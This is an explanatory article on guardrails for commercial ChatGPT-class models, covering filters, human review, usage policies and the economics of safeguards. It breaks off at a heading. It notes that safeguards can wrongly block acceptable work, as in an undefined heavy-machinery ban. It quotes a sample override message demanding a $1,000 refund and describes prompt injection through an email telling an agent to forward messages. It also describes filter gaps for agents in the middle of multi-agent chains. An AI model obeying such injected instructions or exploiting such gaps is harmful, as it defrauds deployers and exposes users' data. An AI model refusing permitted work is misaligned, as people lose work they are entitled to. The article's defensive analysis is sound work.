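# Guardrails and ethical safeguards in the commercial use of ChatGPT-class models

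## The models, the companies and the main safeguards

A ChatGPT-class model is a general-purpose language model, which is software that replies to requests in ordinary language. Companies sell these models as chatbots, as agents that carry out tasks, and as a service that other businesses build into their own software. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Its rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People can use the models to write fraudulent letters as well as polite ones, and any answer may be wrong. The companies that sell and use the models therefore surround them with safeguards, which the industry often calls guardrails. Many of these companies argue that businesses will miss much of the models' benefit without safeguards.

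### Why open-ended output is hard to control

Developers train a language model by running an algorithm over enormous quantities of text. The algorithm adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model is good at predicting how a passage continues. Further training, much of it on people's ratings of sample answers, turns the model into a product that follows instructions and declines some requests, without anyone writing its answers in advance.

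Language models are harder to test than ordinary business software. A refund form with five reason codes and two outcomes has ten combinations, and a programmer can test all ten. A language model accepts any sentence and can return any sentence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^200 possible strings of fifty words. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than a tester could read. Testers therefore check only a sample, which may mislead them because the same question can produce different answers on different occasions, and a request that the model declines in one wording may succeed in another. When something goes wrong, engineers often cannot trace which part of the model produced the fault, so they cannot simply correct a line of code.

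### From the customer to the model and back

The provider trains a model and sells access to it. The deployer is a business that uses the provider's model in its own work or builds it into a product. The user is the person typing, who may be the deployer's customer or employee. One company can be both provider and deployer, as OpenAI is when someone opens ChatGPT on a phone. Between them, providers and deployers rely on five main safeguards.

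| Safeguard | What it is | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Use policy | Written rules on who may use a model, for what, and with which data | Someone puts the model to a harmful or unsuitable use that nobody had ruled out |
| Monitoring | Recording and checking real use to find breaches, errors and misuse | Abuse or a recurring error continues unnoticed after launch |
| User education | Training, guidance and warnings about what a model does reliably and what it does not | People act on false answers or type in data they should keep private |
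| Review | A person's check of a planned application before launch, or of an output before anyone uses it | A risky product goes live, or a bad answer takes effect |
| Filter | Software that inspects requests or answers and blocks, changes or flags those that break a rule | A forbidden request reaches the model, or a forbidden answer reaches the user |

A filter acts on a single message as it passes, while monitoring covers many messages, usually afterwards. Filters also flag some messages that break no rule, an error called a false positive.

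When a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund, some safeguards are already in place. The shop is bound by the provider's use policy, and its staff must follow the shop's own policy on which customer records they may enter into the system. A notice beside the chat window provides a simple form of user education by warning that replies come from software and may contain mistakes.

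The message then passes through the shop's filters. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes a typical arrangement. Simple rules reject messages that are too long or contain blocked terms. Small models check the rest for abuse, off-topic questions and attempts to override the system's instructions. The guide's example of an off-topic question is the height of the Empire State Building, and its example of an override attempt is a message telling the system to ignore its earlier instructions and refund $1,000. If a message fails a check, the customer gets a refusal and the request goes no further.

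Once the kettle complaint passes, the shop's software adds its own instructions, the returns policy and the order record, then sends everything to the provider's model. The model's training is a further safeguard. OpenAI assigns each instruction a level of authority and has a small set of hard rules that neither deployers nor users can override. The provider may also monitor traffic and can cut off an account that breaches its policy.

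The model returns either a reply for the customer or a request that the shop's software run its refund function. The guide advises deployers to rate every such function as low, medium or high risk, according to whether it changes records, whether it can be undone, which permissions it needs and how much money it involves. A large refund should go to a person for approval. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives programmers a procedure in which the software stops before running the function, saves its place, and resumes from there once someone has approved or rejected the action. A final set of filters checks the reply for personal data and unsuitable language, and the shop keeps a log that staff can later search for patterns of mistaken refunds.

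What a check catches depends on where the programmer puts it. In OpenAI's system, when several agents pass work along a chain, the checks on incoming messages run only for the first agent and the checks on outgoing messages run only for the last. Neither check covers a refund issued by an agent in the middle, unless the programmer attaches a check to the refund function itself. Running a filter alongside the model avoids delaying the customer, but the model may start work before the filter detects a problem.

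A courteous reply that gives customers the wrong returns period, such as sixty days instead of thirty, could pass every output filter because it contains no personal data or forbidden words. Catching the error takes a person or a comparison with the written policy. OpenAI's guide gives no figures for how often each layer fails, so it describes a design but does not show that the design works.

### Misuse and unintended harm

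The customer who tries to trick the system out of $1,000 is misusing it. The wrong returns period is an unintended harm, because the customer asked an honest question and the shop wanted to answer it honestly, but the model gave a false answer. These problems need different safeguards. A use policy can forbid fraud and monitoring can expose people who try it repeatedly, but a rule against fraud does not prevent false answers. A warning that answers may be wrong is meant for honest customers and does not deter fraud.

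False answers, which engineers call hallucinations, are the most familiar unintended harm. One airline's chatbot misstated the terms of the airline's reduced fare for bereaved passengers. A model can also reproduce prejudices in its training text and serve some groups worse than others, and this bias may show only when someone compares many answers. Data can leak when an employee pastes a confidential file into an outside service, or when a system reveals one customer's details to another. Over-reliance makes all of these problems worse because errors do the most damage when users have stopped checking the answers.

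*The ethics of ChatGPT* (Stahl and Eke, 2023) is an early review of the wider ethical issues. The two technology ethicists combined the checklists of three established methods for assessing new technologies with a European Parliament list of AI issues, which gave them 93 partly overlapping items. For each item, they briefly described how ChatGPT might help or hurt. They then scored the likelihood and severity of each effect from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two, giving every item one score out of nine for benefit and another for harm.

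Eleven items received the maximum score for benefit, including health, the labour market and people's ability to form their own opinions. Stahl and Eke sorted the thirty items that received the maximum score for harm into social justice and rights, individual needs such as safety and autonomy, culture and identity, and the environment. When they subtracted harm from benefit, responsibility and accountability ranked among the worst, because they expected powerful organisations to use the models to confuse public debate and escape blame.

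The count of thirty against eleven does not show that the harms outweigh the benefits. Autonomy appears three times in the merged list. Two people did all the scoring, based on what the technology could do rather than on records of how people had used it, and Stahl and Eke themselves call the scores "interpretations rather than objective truths". The review is more useful for its breadth, since it includes issues that the safeguards in a shop's chat window cannot address, such as unequal access to the technology.

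Stahl and Eke also show that what counts as misuse is partly a matter of opinion. Scams and fraud are clear cases, but some observers consider using a model to persuade people to vote for a party or buy a product legitimate business, while others consider it abuse. Anyone writing a use policy therefore has to take a side.

### From selected developers to a joint recommendation

Commercial safeguards of this sort are older than ChatGPT. In June 2020 OpenAI opened its first API, which let other companies' software send text to its GPT-3 models and receive text back (OpenAI, 2020). At first it admitted only selected developers. Because the models ran on its own machines, OpenAI could withdraw access from anyone who misused them, which a company cannot do after publishing a model for download.

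OpenAI had to approve every application before launch. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported the proposed use, how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to handle misuse. OpenAI was most worried about products that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. To narrow them, it suggested keeping a person in the loop, restricting who could use the product, limiting it to certain topics, filtering the content, or capping the length of requests and answers. Packt's *Going live*, a guide for programmers, explains that an application counted as live once it served more than five people, including colleagues, and that a developer who launched without permission could lose access without warning.

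In November 2021 OpenAI removed the waiting list for its API, citing progress with its safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). It still reviewed applications before they launched, a requirement it later dropped. OpenAI gave developers a free content filter and banned all adult content from the API because its systems could not reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material.

OpenAI's view of misuse changed with experience. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but many of the hundreds of actors they stopped had other aims, such as promoting dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had recommended limits on output length in 2020 and capped its own outputs to hinder long misleading articles, but a pilot study found that such caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI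 gives no estimate of undetected misuse, so the count of hundreds does not show what share it caught.

Three months later, in June 2022, OpenAI and two other providers, Cohere and AI21 Labs, issued a joint recommendation in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). They presented it as a way to reduce risk and so achieve the technology's "full promise". Its measures fall under three headings.

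- Prohibit misuse. Providers should publish usage guidelines that forbid material harm, for instance through spam, fraud or astroturfing (campaigns that pose as spontaneous public support). The guidelines should name fields that need extra scrutiny and rule out unsuitable high-risk uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics. Providers should enforce the rules with measures such as rate limits, content filters, approval of applications before launch and monitoring for unusual activity.
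- Mitigate unintentional harm. Providers should evaluate their models thoroughly, reduce sources of bias in the training data and use techniques such as learning from human feedback to make unsafe behaviour rarer. They should also document known weaknesses, such as bias or insecure code, because prevention will sometimes fail, and describe safe practice for particular models and uses.
- Collaborate with stakeholders. Providers should build teams with diverse backgrounds, seek outside opinion and disclose what they learn about safety and misuse. They should treat the workers who label data and review outputs with respect, which includes letting labellers opt out of a given task.

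Anthropic, Google and Microsoft provided statements of support. Percy Liang, who directed a Stanford research centre on such models, commended a "first step" and asked for more voices from academia, industry and civil society. The recommendation contains no numerical standard, no deadline and no body to check compliance. It also offers little guidance for deployers. It does not mention training their staff or having someone approve a refund, and the nearest item advises providers to document safe practice. A year later, Stahl and Eke judged that developers took ethics seriously but still concentrated on immediate harm, at the expense of broader questions such as inclusion, access and jobs.

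### What changes when the model acts

The recommendation dates from when commercial models mostly returned text, but agents also take actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent plans a step, carries it out with a tool such as an email account or an expenses program, takes in the result, adjusts the plan and repeats until the task is done or it needs a person. An agent's mistake can therefore move the money before anyone reads its output, whereas a chatbot's mistake about the kettle leaves the customer misinformed.

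Attackers can also target agents through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will process. An agent searching an inbox might find an email with instructions to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, and a filter that checks only what the user types will miss it. Deployers therefore have to decide which tools and data an agent can reach, as well as what it may write. Anthropic lets its users permit some actions outright, such as reading a calendar, and require approval for others, such as sending an invitation. People stop paying attention to repeated approval requests during a long task, so Anthropic's coding product also offers a mode in which the user approves the whole plan at the start.

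Many agents already run with some protection of this kind. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify 998,481 actions that agents took through its API in late 2025 and early 2026. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

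Those figures reflect how the actions appeared to Anthropic. It could examine only single actions on this channel, without reliably linking them into whole tasks, and it has little view of the systems its customers build. An agent that seems to Anthropic to issue refunds alone may in fact send every one to a clerk at the shop.

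## Why missing safeguards might limit the benefits

In 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs linked safeguards to achieving the technology's full promise. They did not spell out their argument, but it is roughly as follows.

1. ChatGPT-class models could do a great deal of valuable work.
2. Without safeguards, some of that work will go wrong and some people will misuse the models.
3. The errors and misuse will cost users more than the work is worth, or will keep them from using the models at all.
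4. Safeguards can prevent enough of this trouble to repay what they cost.
5. So without safeguards, much of the benefit will never be realised.

The conclusion depends on the claim about cost, because safeguards can also reduce benefits by slowing work down or refusing acceptable requests. The relevant measure is realisable benefit, the part of a model's potential value that remains for users after errors, costs, restrictions and unused opportunities.

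### Early versions of the argument

In its March 2022 account of misuse, OpenAI reported that developers "overwhelmingly prefer" InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow users' intentions, to the original GPT-3. OpenAI had developed it for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and had no commercial motive at first. Customers liked it because it stayed on task, produced fewer harmful or incorrect answers, and needed fewer examples in their requests to steer it. OpenAI's limits on the number of requests, which it had introduced to combat spam, also helped customers control their spending.

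OpenAI gave no figure for the developers' preference, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the preferences of about 40 hired contractors. The contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the models' answers. OpenAI trained a separate model to predict the rankings, then created InstructGPT by adjusting GPT-3 to produce answers that this model scored highly. When contractors compared the largest versions, they preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given some worked examples. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, against 41% for GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

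This is good evidence that people want a model that does what they ask, but weak evidence that they want one with restrictions. During training, the contractors put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, and the finished model usually carried out harmful instructions. When told to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also found that the new training made the model worse at some standard tests, which they called an "alignment tax", though they recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training text. They warned that developers might not adopt a method with a high tax.

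The claim about ethics has weaker support. Gozalo-Brizuela and Garrido-Merchán (2023), in *ChatGPT is not all you need*, surveyed models that generate text, images, video and sound. They concluded that the models "need to be constrained because of a lack of understanding of ethics", and mentioned faked videos as an example, but they did not say that this lack reduced the benefits. A few months later, Sison, Daza and colleagues (2023), including Gozalo-Brizuela and Garrido-Merchán, cited the survey in *ChatGPT* for the view that a lack of ethical understanding "prevents the new technology from achieving full potential".

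Neither paper measures the lost potential. Sison and colleagues report that ethical problems did not dampen public enthusiasm, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. That does not refute the argument, because someone may happily use a chatbot to write a birthday speech but still keep it away from patient records. Anyone looking for the lost benefit therefore has to examine particular uses and how the benefit gets lost.

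### Four routes to lost benefit

Missing safeguards might limit the benefits of AI most obviously by discouraging people from using it. In interviews for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), decision-makers said that they weighed legal, professional and reputational liability before adopting AI tools, and that uncertainty about who would be liable could put them off. One said judges might avoid AI because a wrong decision could become a "political liability" if they later ran for office. The interviewees were more optimistic about low-stakes uses. Several complained that AI tools fitted badly with their existing work, a problem that no safeguard would solve.

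People who use a model may lose money when it fails, and the loss can far exceed the value of the task, especially if the failure is public. Sison and colleagues report that Google's hasty launch of its chatbot Bard erased $100 billion of the company's market value.

Users can avoid some failures by checking everything, but the checking takes up the time the model saved. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) models this trade-off for companies that use language models in security operations. The more work a deployment leaves to the human analyst, the more accurate the language model must be for the deployment to be profitable. For the more accurate models, the analyst's remaining work affected the return much more than the cost of redoing faulty work did. A safeguard that lets people safely check less could therefore be very valuable.

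Companies may also respond to missing safeguards by using AI output without checking it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task is falling fast, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce experts and on how long mistakes take to show. Under pressure to automate, companies deploy unverified work, and hidden risks build up. If that is right, missing safeguards will not slow adoption at first, and the losses will come later, when the unverified work fails.

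Finally, an authority may order a product off the market, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT in 2023, or the seller may withdraw it. Careful users then lose the product along with careless ones, so safeguards are partly a shared concern. A law firm that checks every answer, for example, can still lose its chatbot because of what happened to someone else.

Adding up the losses from all four routes would be a mistake, because a company that never adopts a model cannot lose money through its errors. A company that abandons a model after an expensive error, however, loses both money and future benefit.

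### A simple model of net value

Simple arithmetic shows when a safeguard is worth having. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The figures below are invented and could be in dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Value of each task the agent handles | 10 |
| p | Probability that a task ends in a failure | 0.02 |
| L | Loss from each failure | 600 |
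| c | Cost of the safeguard per task | 1 |
| r | Share of failures that the safeguard prevents | 0.5 |
| b | Share of value lost because the safeguard blocks acceptable tasks | 0 or 0.4 |

The net value of a task is:

(1 − b)v − c − (1 − r)pL

Without a safeguard, b, c and r are all zero. The expected loss is 0.02 × 600 = 12, so each task is worth 10 − 12 = −2, and the shop would do better to switch the agent off. A safeguard that costs 1 and prevents half the failures cuts the expected loss to 6. If it blocks nothing by mistake, each task is worth 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, so the safeguard makes the agent profitable, as the argument implies.

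If the safeguard also wrongly blocks tasks that account for 40% of the value, each task is worth 6 − 1 − 6 = −1. That is slightly better than running the agent unprotected, but the shop would again do better to switch the agent off. With these figures, the agent is worth running only if wrong blocking removes less than 30% of the value.

In general, adding a safeguard improves on unprotected use when rpL exceeds c + bv, that is, when the losses it prevents exceed its cost plus the value it blocks. The result depends heavily on how bad a failure is. The next table assumes no wrong blocking and changes only the loss per failure.

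| Loss per failure | Net value without the safeguard | Net value with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 300 | 4 | 6 |
| 600 | −2 | 3 |
| 1,000 | −10 | −1 |

If the loss is below 100, the safeguard costs more than it saves. Between 100 and 500 it adds value, but the agent is worth using without it. The shop needs the safeguard to get any benefit only when the loss is between 500 and 900. Above 900, this safeguard is too weak to make the agent worthwhile. The claim that much of the benefit will never be realised without safeguards therefore depends on how many uses fall between 500 and 900. Issuing refunds might fall in that range, but drafting a birthday speech almost certainly does not.

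The same formula applies to human checking. If a clerk's check costs 8 per task and prevents 90% of failures, the net value is 10 − 8 − 1.2 = 0.8. The clerk catches far more failures than the cheap safeguard but leaves the shop with less value. The formula is unnecessary when people stay away or the shop is forced to withdraw the agent, because a task that nobody gives to the agent is worth nothing to the shop.

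This simplified model treats v as the value of every unblocked task, so L has to include the value of a failed task as well as the damage. Similarly, r has to include failures that the safeguard prevented only because it blocked an acceptable task. *RADE* (2026), a framework for comparing deployed language-model systems, uses a similar net value but counts the undelivered task separately from the damage. It also shows why subtracting costs is better than dividing by them. In one comparison, the first system has the higher ratio, 20 to 9, but the second has the higher net value, 0.80 to 0.19, because a very low-cost system can have a high ratio while delivering very little.

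More importantly, *RADE* sets a limit on severe harms that the system must not exceed, however much value it would gain by doing so. This seems right for something like unsafe medical advice, because under the simple formula a large enough v would justify any number of injured patients.

Averages also hide the danger of a single large loss. An expected loss of 12 per task is manageable for a large retailer, but one failure costing 600,000 could bankrupt a small one, even if such failures were very rare. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates companies deciding whether to adopt AI and buy insurance. With insurance, adoption ended at 84.38% rather than 74.97%, and an average of 1.33 companies went bankrupt rather than 4.33. Language models made the companies' decisions, so the results are weak evidence of how real companies would behave. But the logic is sound, and it complicates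 the argument that missing safeguards limit AI's benefits, because some companies that avoid AI may need compensation for failures more than they need fewer failures.

### Why no general filter can be perfect

A perfect filter would stop every forbidden answer and let every permitted one through (r = 1 and b = 0). In November 2026, Amer, Kinczel and Long proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, if a language model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter for a policy exists if and only if the policy is decidable. This means that some algorithm can determine in finite time, for any text, whether the policy forbids it.

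Half of the proof is immediate, because an algorithm that decides the policy can itself serve as the filter. For the other half, suppose somebody has a perfect filter and wants to know whether a certain text is forbidden. They can run the language model on every possible prompt, with every possible setting of its random choices, until it produces that text. The search must end, since the model can produce any text. They then give the prompt and the text to the filter and see whether it blocks the text. This procedure would take impractically long, but it is an algorithm that decides the policy. So if no such algorithm exists, neither does a perfect filter.

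Some policies that companies might well want are undecidable. For example, a company might ban any program that would ever delete the customer database. Someone could take any program and write a new one that runs it, then deletes the database if it finishes. To determine whether the new program breaks the rule, a filter would have to determine whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program.

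Engineers also cannot fix such a filter by correcting its mistakes one at a time, because it must be wrong about infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only a finite number, they could add a list of exceptions and have a perfect filter, which is impossible. A filter that blocks everything forbidden must therefore also block infinitely many permitted texts.

The theorem is less of a problem for filters than it sounds, because it counts texts regardless of how often each one comes up. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, some filter stops everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted answers as rarely as desired. They do not give a general way to build it, and how often real filters err has to be tested. Real products also limit the length of answers, so there are only finitely many forbidden texts. A perfect filter therefore exists in principle, although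 there is no general method for finding it.

Narrower rules may be easy to enforce perfectly. A simple program can find every occurrence of a banned phrase. Software that monitors a program as it runs can stop it just before a harmful action, even though no filter can tell from the text of every program whether it will do something harmful. Monitoring works if the company can list the harmful actions and the software can detect and stop every one of them. For example, a shop could block all refunds above $500 at the refund function without judging the agent's intentions from its words.

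The theorem means that no one can promise a perfect filter, but the economic argument for safeguards doesn't require one. A filter passes the test in the previous section if it prevents more loss than it causes. The example safeguard let half the failures through and still raised the value of a task from −2 to 3.

Deliberate attacks are a more practical worry, because attackers look for the requests that the filter gets wrong. Amer and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the expected loss per use by multiplying the probability that a use is an attack, the attacker's chance of success, and the smallest loss from a success. If one use in a thousand is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success causes a loss of at least 60,000, the expected loss is at least 6 per use, however well the filter handles ordinary customers.

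They also point out that wrongly blocking a response can itself be dangerous. A security tool might refuse to suggest an unfamiliar technique that would have exposed a vulnerability. The formula counts such a refusal only as lost value, so it may make a strict filter look safer than it is.

### When someone else bears the loss

So far, the shop has borne the whole loss from each failure. Suppose instead that outsiders bear 90% of it, perhaps because the agent exposes customers' details and the customers suffer the resulting fraud. Each failure then costs the shop only 60. Without the safeguard, the shop earns 10 − 1.2 = 8.8 per task. With the safeguard, and assuming it blocks nothing wrongly, the shop earns 10 − 1 − 0.6 = 8.4. The shop therefore makes more money without the safeguard, although society as a whole would gain 5 per task from having it.

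With these figures, the safeguard pays for itself only if the shop bears more than a sixth of the loss. Below that share, the argument fails as advice to the shop, which gets its benefit without the safeguard while other people bear most of the loss. The argument's most serious weakness is that it relies on companies' self-interest, a motive that is weakest when the victims have no dealings with the company.

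OpenAI conceded much of this in 2022, in the same discussion that praised InstructGPT, writing that the synergies between safety and usefulness "will not always occur". More powerful systems may take longer to evaluate and align, and the delay costs their makers immediate profit. A product that benefits its users may also harm society. For example, fully automated copywriting could help its publishers but damage the wider supply of information. OpenAI said it was committed to safety research even when this conflicted with commercial usefulness, but that commitment is not a commercial reason to do the research.

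Users can put some pressure on providers by leaving unsafe products. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a repeated game between users and developers. It defines trust as checking less often, since each check is a burden on the user. Developers can save money by making an unsafe product, but may face a penalty for it.

In an example of their game with invented numbers, a developer earns 4 in every round in which a user adopts its product, safety costs 1 per round, there is no penalty, and the game lasts ten rounds. If users adopt without checking, an unsafe developer earns 4 per round and a safe one earns 3. If users check every time and leave after the first unsafe round, the unsafe developer earns 4 once, an average of 0.4 per round, while the safe one still earns 3 per round. But once developers are safe, users can save money by no longer checking, and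 unsafe products then become more profitable again.

Bashir and colleagues found three stable outcomes in their game: unsafe products that nobody uses, unsafe products that nearly everybody uses, and safe products that nearly everybody uses. The safe outcome arises when the penalty for unsafe products exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can check products at least occasionally. People who argue that missing safeguards limit the benefits usually have the first outcome in mind. The second is just as possible, and ChatGPT's early growth shows that people will adopt a product quickly despite well-known faults. The game also assumes that the user suffers the harm, but users have much less reason to leave a product when it harms somebody else.

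Competition between deployers could help as well. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancellations. Accidents cost the agencies money, so an agency that invests in safety lowers its costs and can take sales from its rivals. Competition therefore generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But the provider may invest too little, because its work makes every agency safer and it recovers only part of the gain through its fees.

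That result is encouraging for deployers, but it depends on some favorable assumptions. It assumes that deployers bear the losses from accidents and that extra investment in safety never makes the AI model less useful, which leaves out the possibility of safeguards wrongly blocking requests. The main welfare measure excludes direct harm to consumers, and the analysis does not cover catastrophes. If the agencies' customers bore most of the losses, the agencies, like the shop, would have much less reason to invest in safety.

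Making companies or professionals liable for harm can drive users away before it makes a product any safer. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) considers a diagnostic tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients. A doctor faces a penalty if she follows the tool's wrong advice for one of these patients. When the penalty is small, the tool's maker does little to improve it and the doctor consults it less for these patients, so a rule meant to protect them reduces their access to the technology. As the penalty grows, the maker finds it worthwhile to improve the tool for them, and the doctor uses it more again. Requiring equal accuracy is not necessarily better, because the maker may comply mostly by letting accuracy fall for the other patients, and both groups can end up worse off.

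Minimum safety standards can backfire too. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a provider that builds a general model and a deployer that adapts it, both of which can add to the product's safety. Suppose revenue is twice the final level of safety, the two companies split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without a minimum standard, each adds 0.5, so safety reaches 1.0 and each earns 0.75.

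Suppose a regulator requires the deployer, but not the provider, to reach a safety level of 0.9. The provider can stop investing in safety, because the deployer will have to reach 0.9 on its own. The provider's profit rises to 0.9, the deployer's falls to 0.09, and safety drops from 1.0 to 0.9. If the regulator instead requires the provider to reach 0.6 and the deployer to bring the finished product to 1.2, each company earns 0.84. Both make more money than they did without regulation, and the product is safer. Neither would have made the extra investment alone, since it would have paid the whole cost and received half the revenue.

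Tsoy does not find this backfiring effect, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost model and leaving out competition between deployers and the details of bargaining. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards never reduce investment in safety. But very strict standards cut profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market, in which case users lose the benefit because of the safeguard.

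## What providers' terms, company policies and laws require

In the models of Laufer and Tsoy, a safety standard is a number that companies meet. Real standards are documents, such as a provider's use policy, an employer's rules for its staff or a statute. They are good evidence of what their writers promised or forbade and whom they intend to hold responsible, but not of whether anyone complies.

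### The rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026. The latest update to Anthropic's *Usage Policy* was due to take effect on November 12, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024 and is much shorter.

All three companies ban obvious abuses, including child sexual abuse material, terrorism, fraud, cyberattacks and attempts to bypass their safeguards. They differ more on legal and often respectable uses.

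| Use or duty | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | Bans it | Bans deception and voter suppression | Bans misleading claims meant to deceive |
| Sexually explicit text | Has no general ban | Bans it | Bans it, with possible exceptions |
| Rejecting job applicants | Requires human review | Requires review by a qualified person and disclosure to the applicant | Requires human supervision |
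| Telling customers that a chatbot is AI | Has no general rule in this policy | Requires it in the product or at the start of each chat | Bans passing off output as purely human work in order to deceive |

A candidate can therefore get help with an honest leaflet from Claude or Gemini but not from ChatGPT. Stahl and Eke point out that people disagree about what counts as misuse, and the providers disagree about it too.

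Human review is the requirement that matters most to deployers. OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes actions without it in twelve sensitive areas, including housing, credit, medicine and migration, but does not say who the reviewer should be. Anthropic lists eleven areas and requires the reviewer to have the training or experience to evaluate the output, any licence the law requires for the work, and the authority to change the recommendation. The reviewer remains responsible for the result.

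Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that are entirely in favour of the person affected. An insurer may let the model pay a claim in full without review, but a qualified person must check every refusal and partial payment. This is a sensible way to save money on human checks, because a mistaken payment costs the insurer that chose to use the model. A mistaken refusal would hurt the customer, who did not make that choice.

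In its earlier *Usage policy update*, Anthropic said these requirements applied only to consumer-facing output, not to dealings between businesses. They now apply to anyone who uses the model for a high-risk recommendation, so an employer that ranks applicants with an internal tool has to follow them. Anthropic now also requires that someone be able to stop machinery at any time, and that a controller that does not depend on the model's output enforce limits on matters such as speed or dose.

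Both companies leave much of the work of safeguarding to deployers. Anthropic holds them responsible for whatever their agents do through tools and connected systems. OpenAI forbids them to offer tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. If the online shop's agent advises customers on their legal rights over a broken kettle, the shop may have to answer to its provider as well as to its customers.

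Providers mostly penalize breaches by limiting or ending service. Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, or end it. OpenAI may withdraw access or impose other penalties, and users can appeal. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* explains that Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to find breaches, and that repeated breaches may lead to restrictions on a user's whole Google account. That could be a heavier penalty than losing access to a chatbot, since the same account may hold the user's email.

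All three policies allow exceptions. OpenAI grants them to approved partners case by case, Anthropic may adjust its restrictions for government customers, and Google may make exceptions for art, science, education or a substantial public benefit. Readers cannot tell from the public policies which customers have privately agreed rules.

### Counting the prohibitions

The most systematic comparison of acceptable use policies is now mainly of historical interest. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) covers the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. Klyman, a researcher at Stanford, read each policy line by line and listed every distinct prohibited use, then reread them all to record which developers prohibited each of the 127 uses on the list.

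Anthropic had the most prohibitions, with 69, followed by OpenAI and Cohere with 46 each. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had six. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 of the 30 policies, child sexual abuse in 21, medical advice in eight and weapons in seven. All 30 policies banned illegal content in general, which already covers child abuse material but not most misinformation. The higher count for misinformation is therefore weak evidence for Klyman's suggestion that some developers may care more about political and reputational risk than about harm or legal liability.

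The same caution applies to the totals, because Klyman counted a prohibition only if the wording nearly matched. A policy with one broad clause therefore scores lower than one that spells out the same ban in ten parts.

He also measured agreement between pairs of developers as the share of the 127 items that both prohibited or neither did. This measure depends partly on how many prohibitions each developer has. The Technology Innovation Institute had six and the American company Together had seven, so they were bound to agree on about 90% of items even if they had no prohibition in common. Anthropic had so many more than the Institute that the two could not have agreed on more than about 50%. But the number of prohibitions doesn't explain all the disagreement. Anthropic and Cohere could have agreed on as much as 82% of items and actually agreed on less than 60%.

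Such differences are a nuisance for companies that resell several providers' models, as Amazon's cloud service did with Anthropic's, Cohere's and others. A reseller could enforce each developer's rules separately, but Klyman found little evidence that resellers were doing this. It could instead apply the strictest version of every rule to all its customers, but they would then lose uses that their model's developer allows.

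Broad rules can also prohibit useful work by accident. Meta's policy for Llama 2 banned uses related to operating "heavy machinery" that presented a risk of injury, but did not define the term. A robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands might have violated the policy. This is wrongly blocked value in the earlier formula, and it arises before anyone has built a filter.

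Developers published much less about how they enforced their policies. An earlier version of Klyman's study reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. By 2024, ten of 14 disclosed some details, eight said whether users could appeal, and Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. That could mean that nobody had broken the rules, that Google had not caught those who did, or that it had acted under another policy.

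Davidson, Burnat and colleagues made a similar comparison of five providers in November 2025 (*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, 2026). Anthropic's terms covered all 15 of their broad categories of rule, OpenAI's covered 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's 8 and xAI's 7. Such counts depend a good deal on who makes them. The categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own terms, which favours those two companies, and Google's entry for privacy was left blank although its policy bans violations of privacy rights.

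Under OpenAI's service terms, its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health and announced that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. The two statements are compatible, because answering a general question about sleep is not the same as treating a patient. But a user who hears mostly the second could easily misjudge what the company has accepted responsibility for.

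### Who carries the blame

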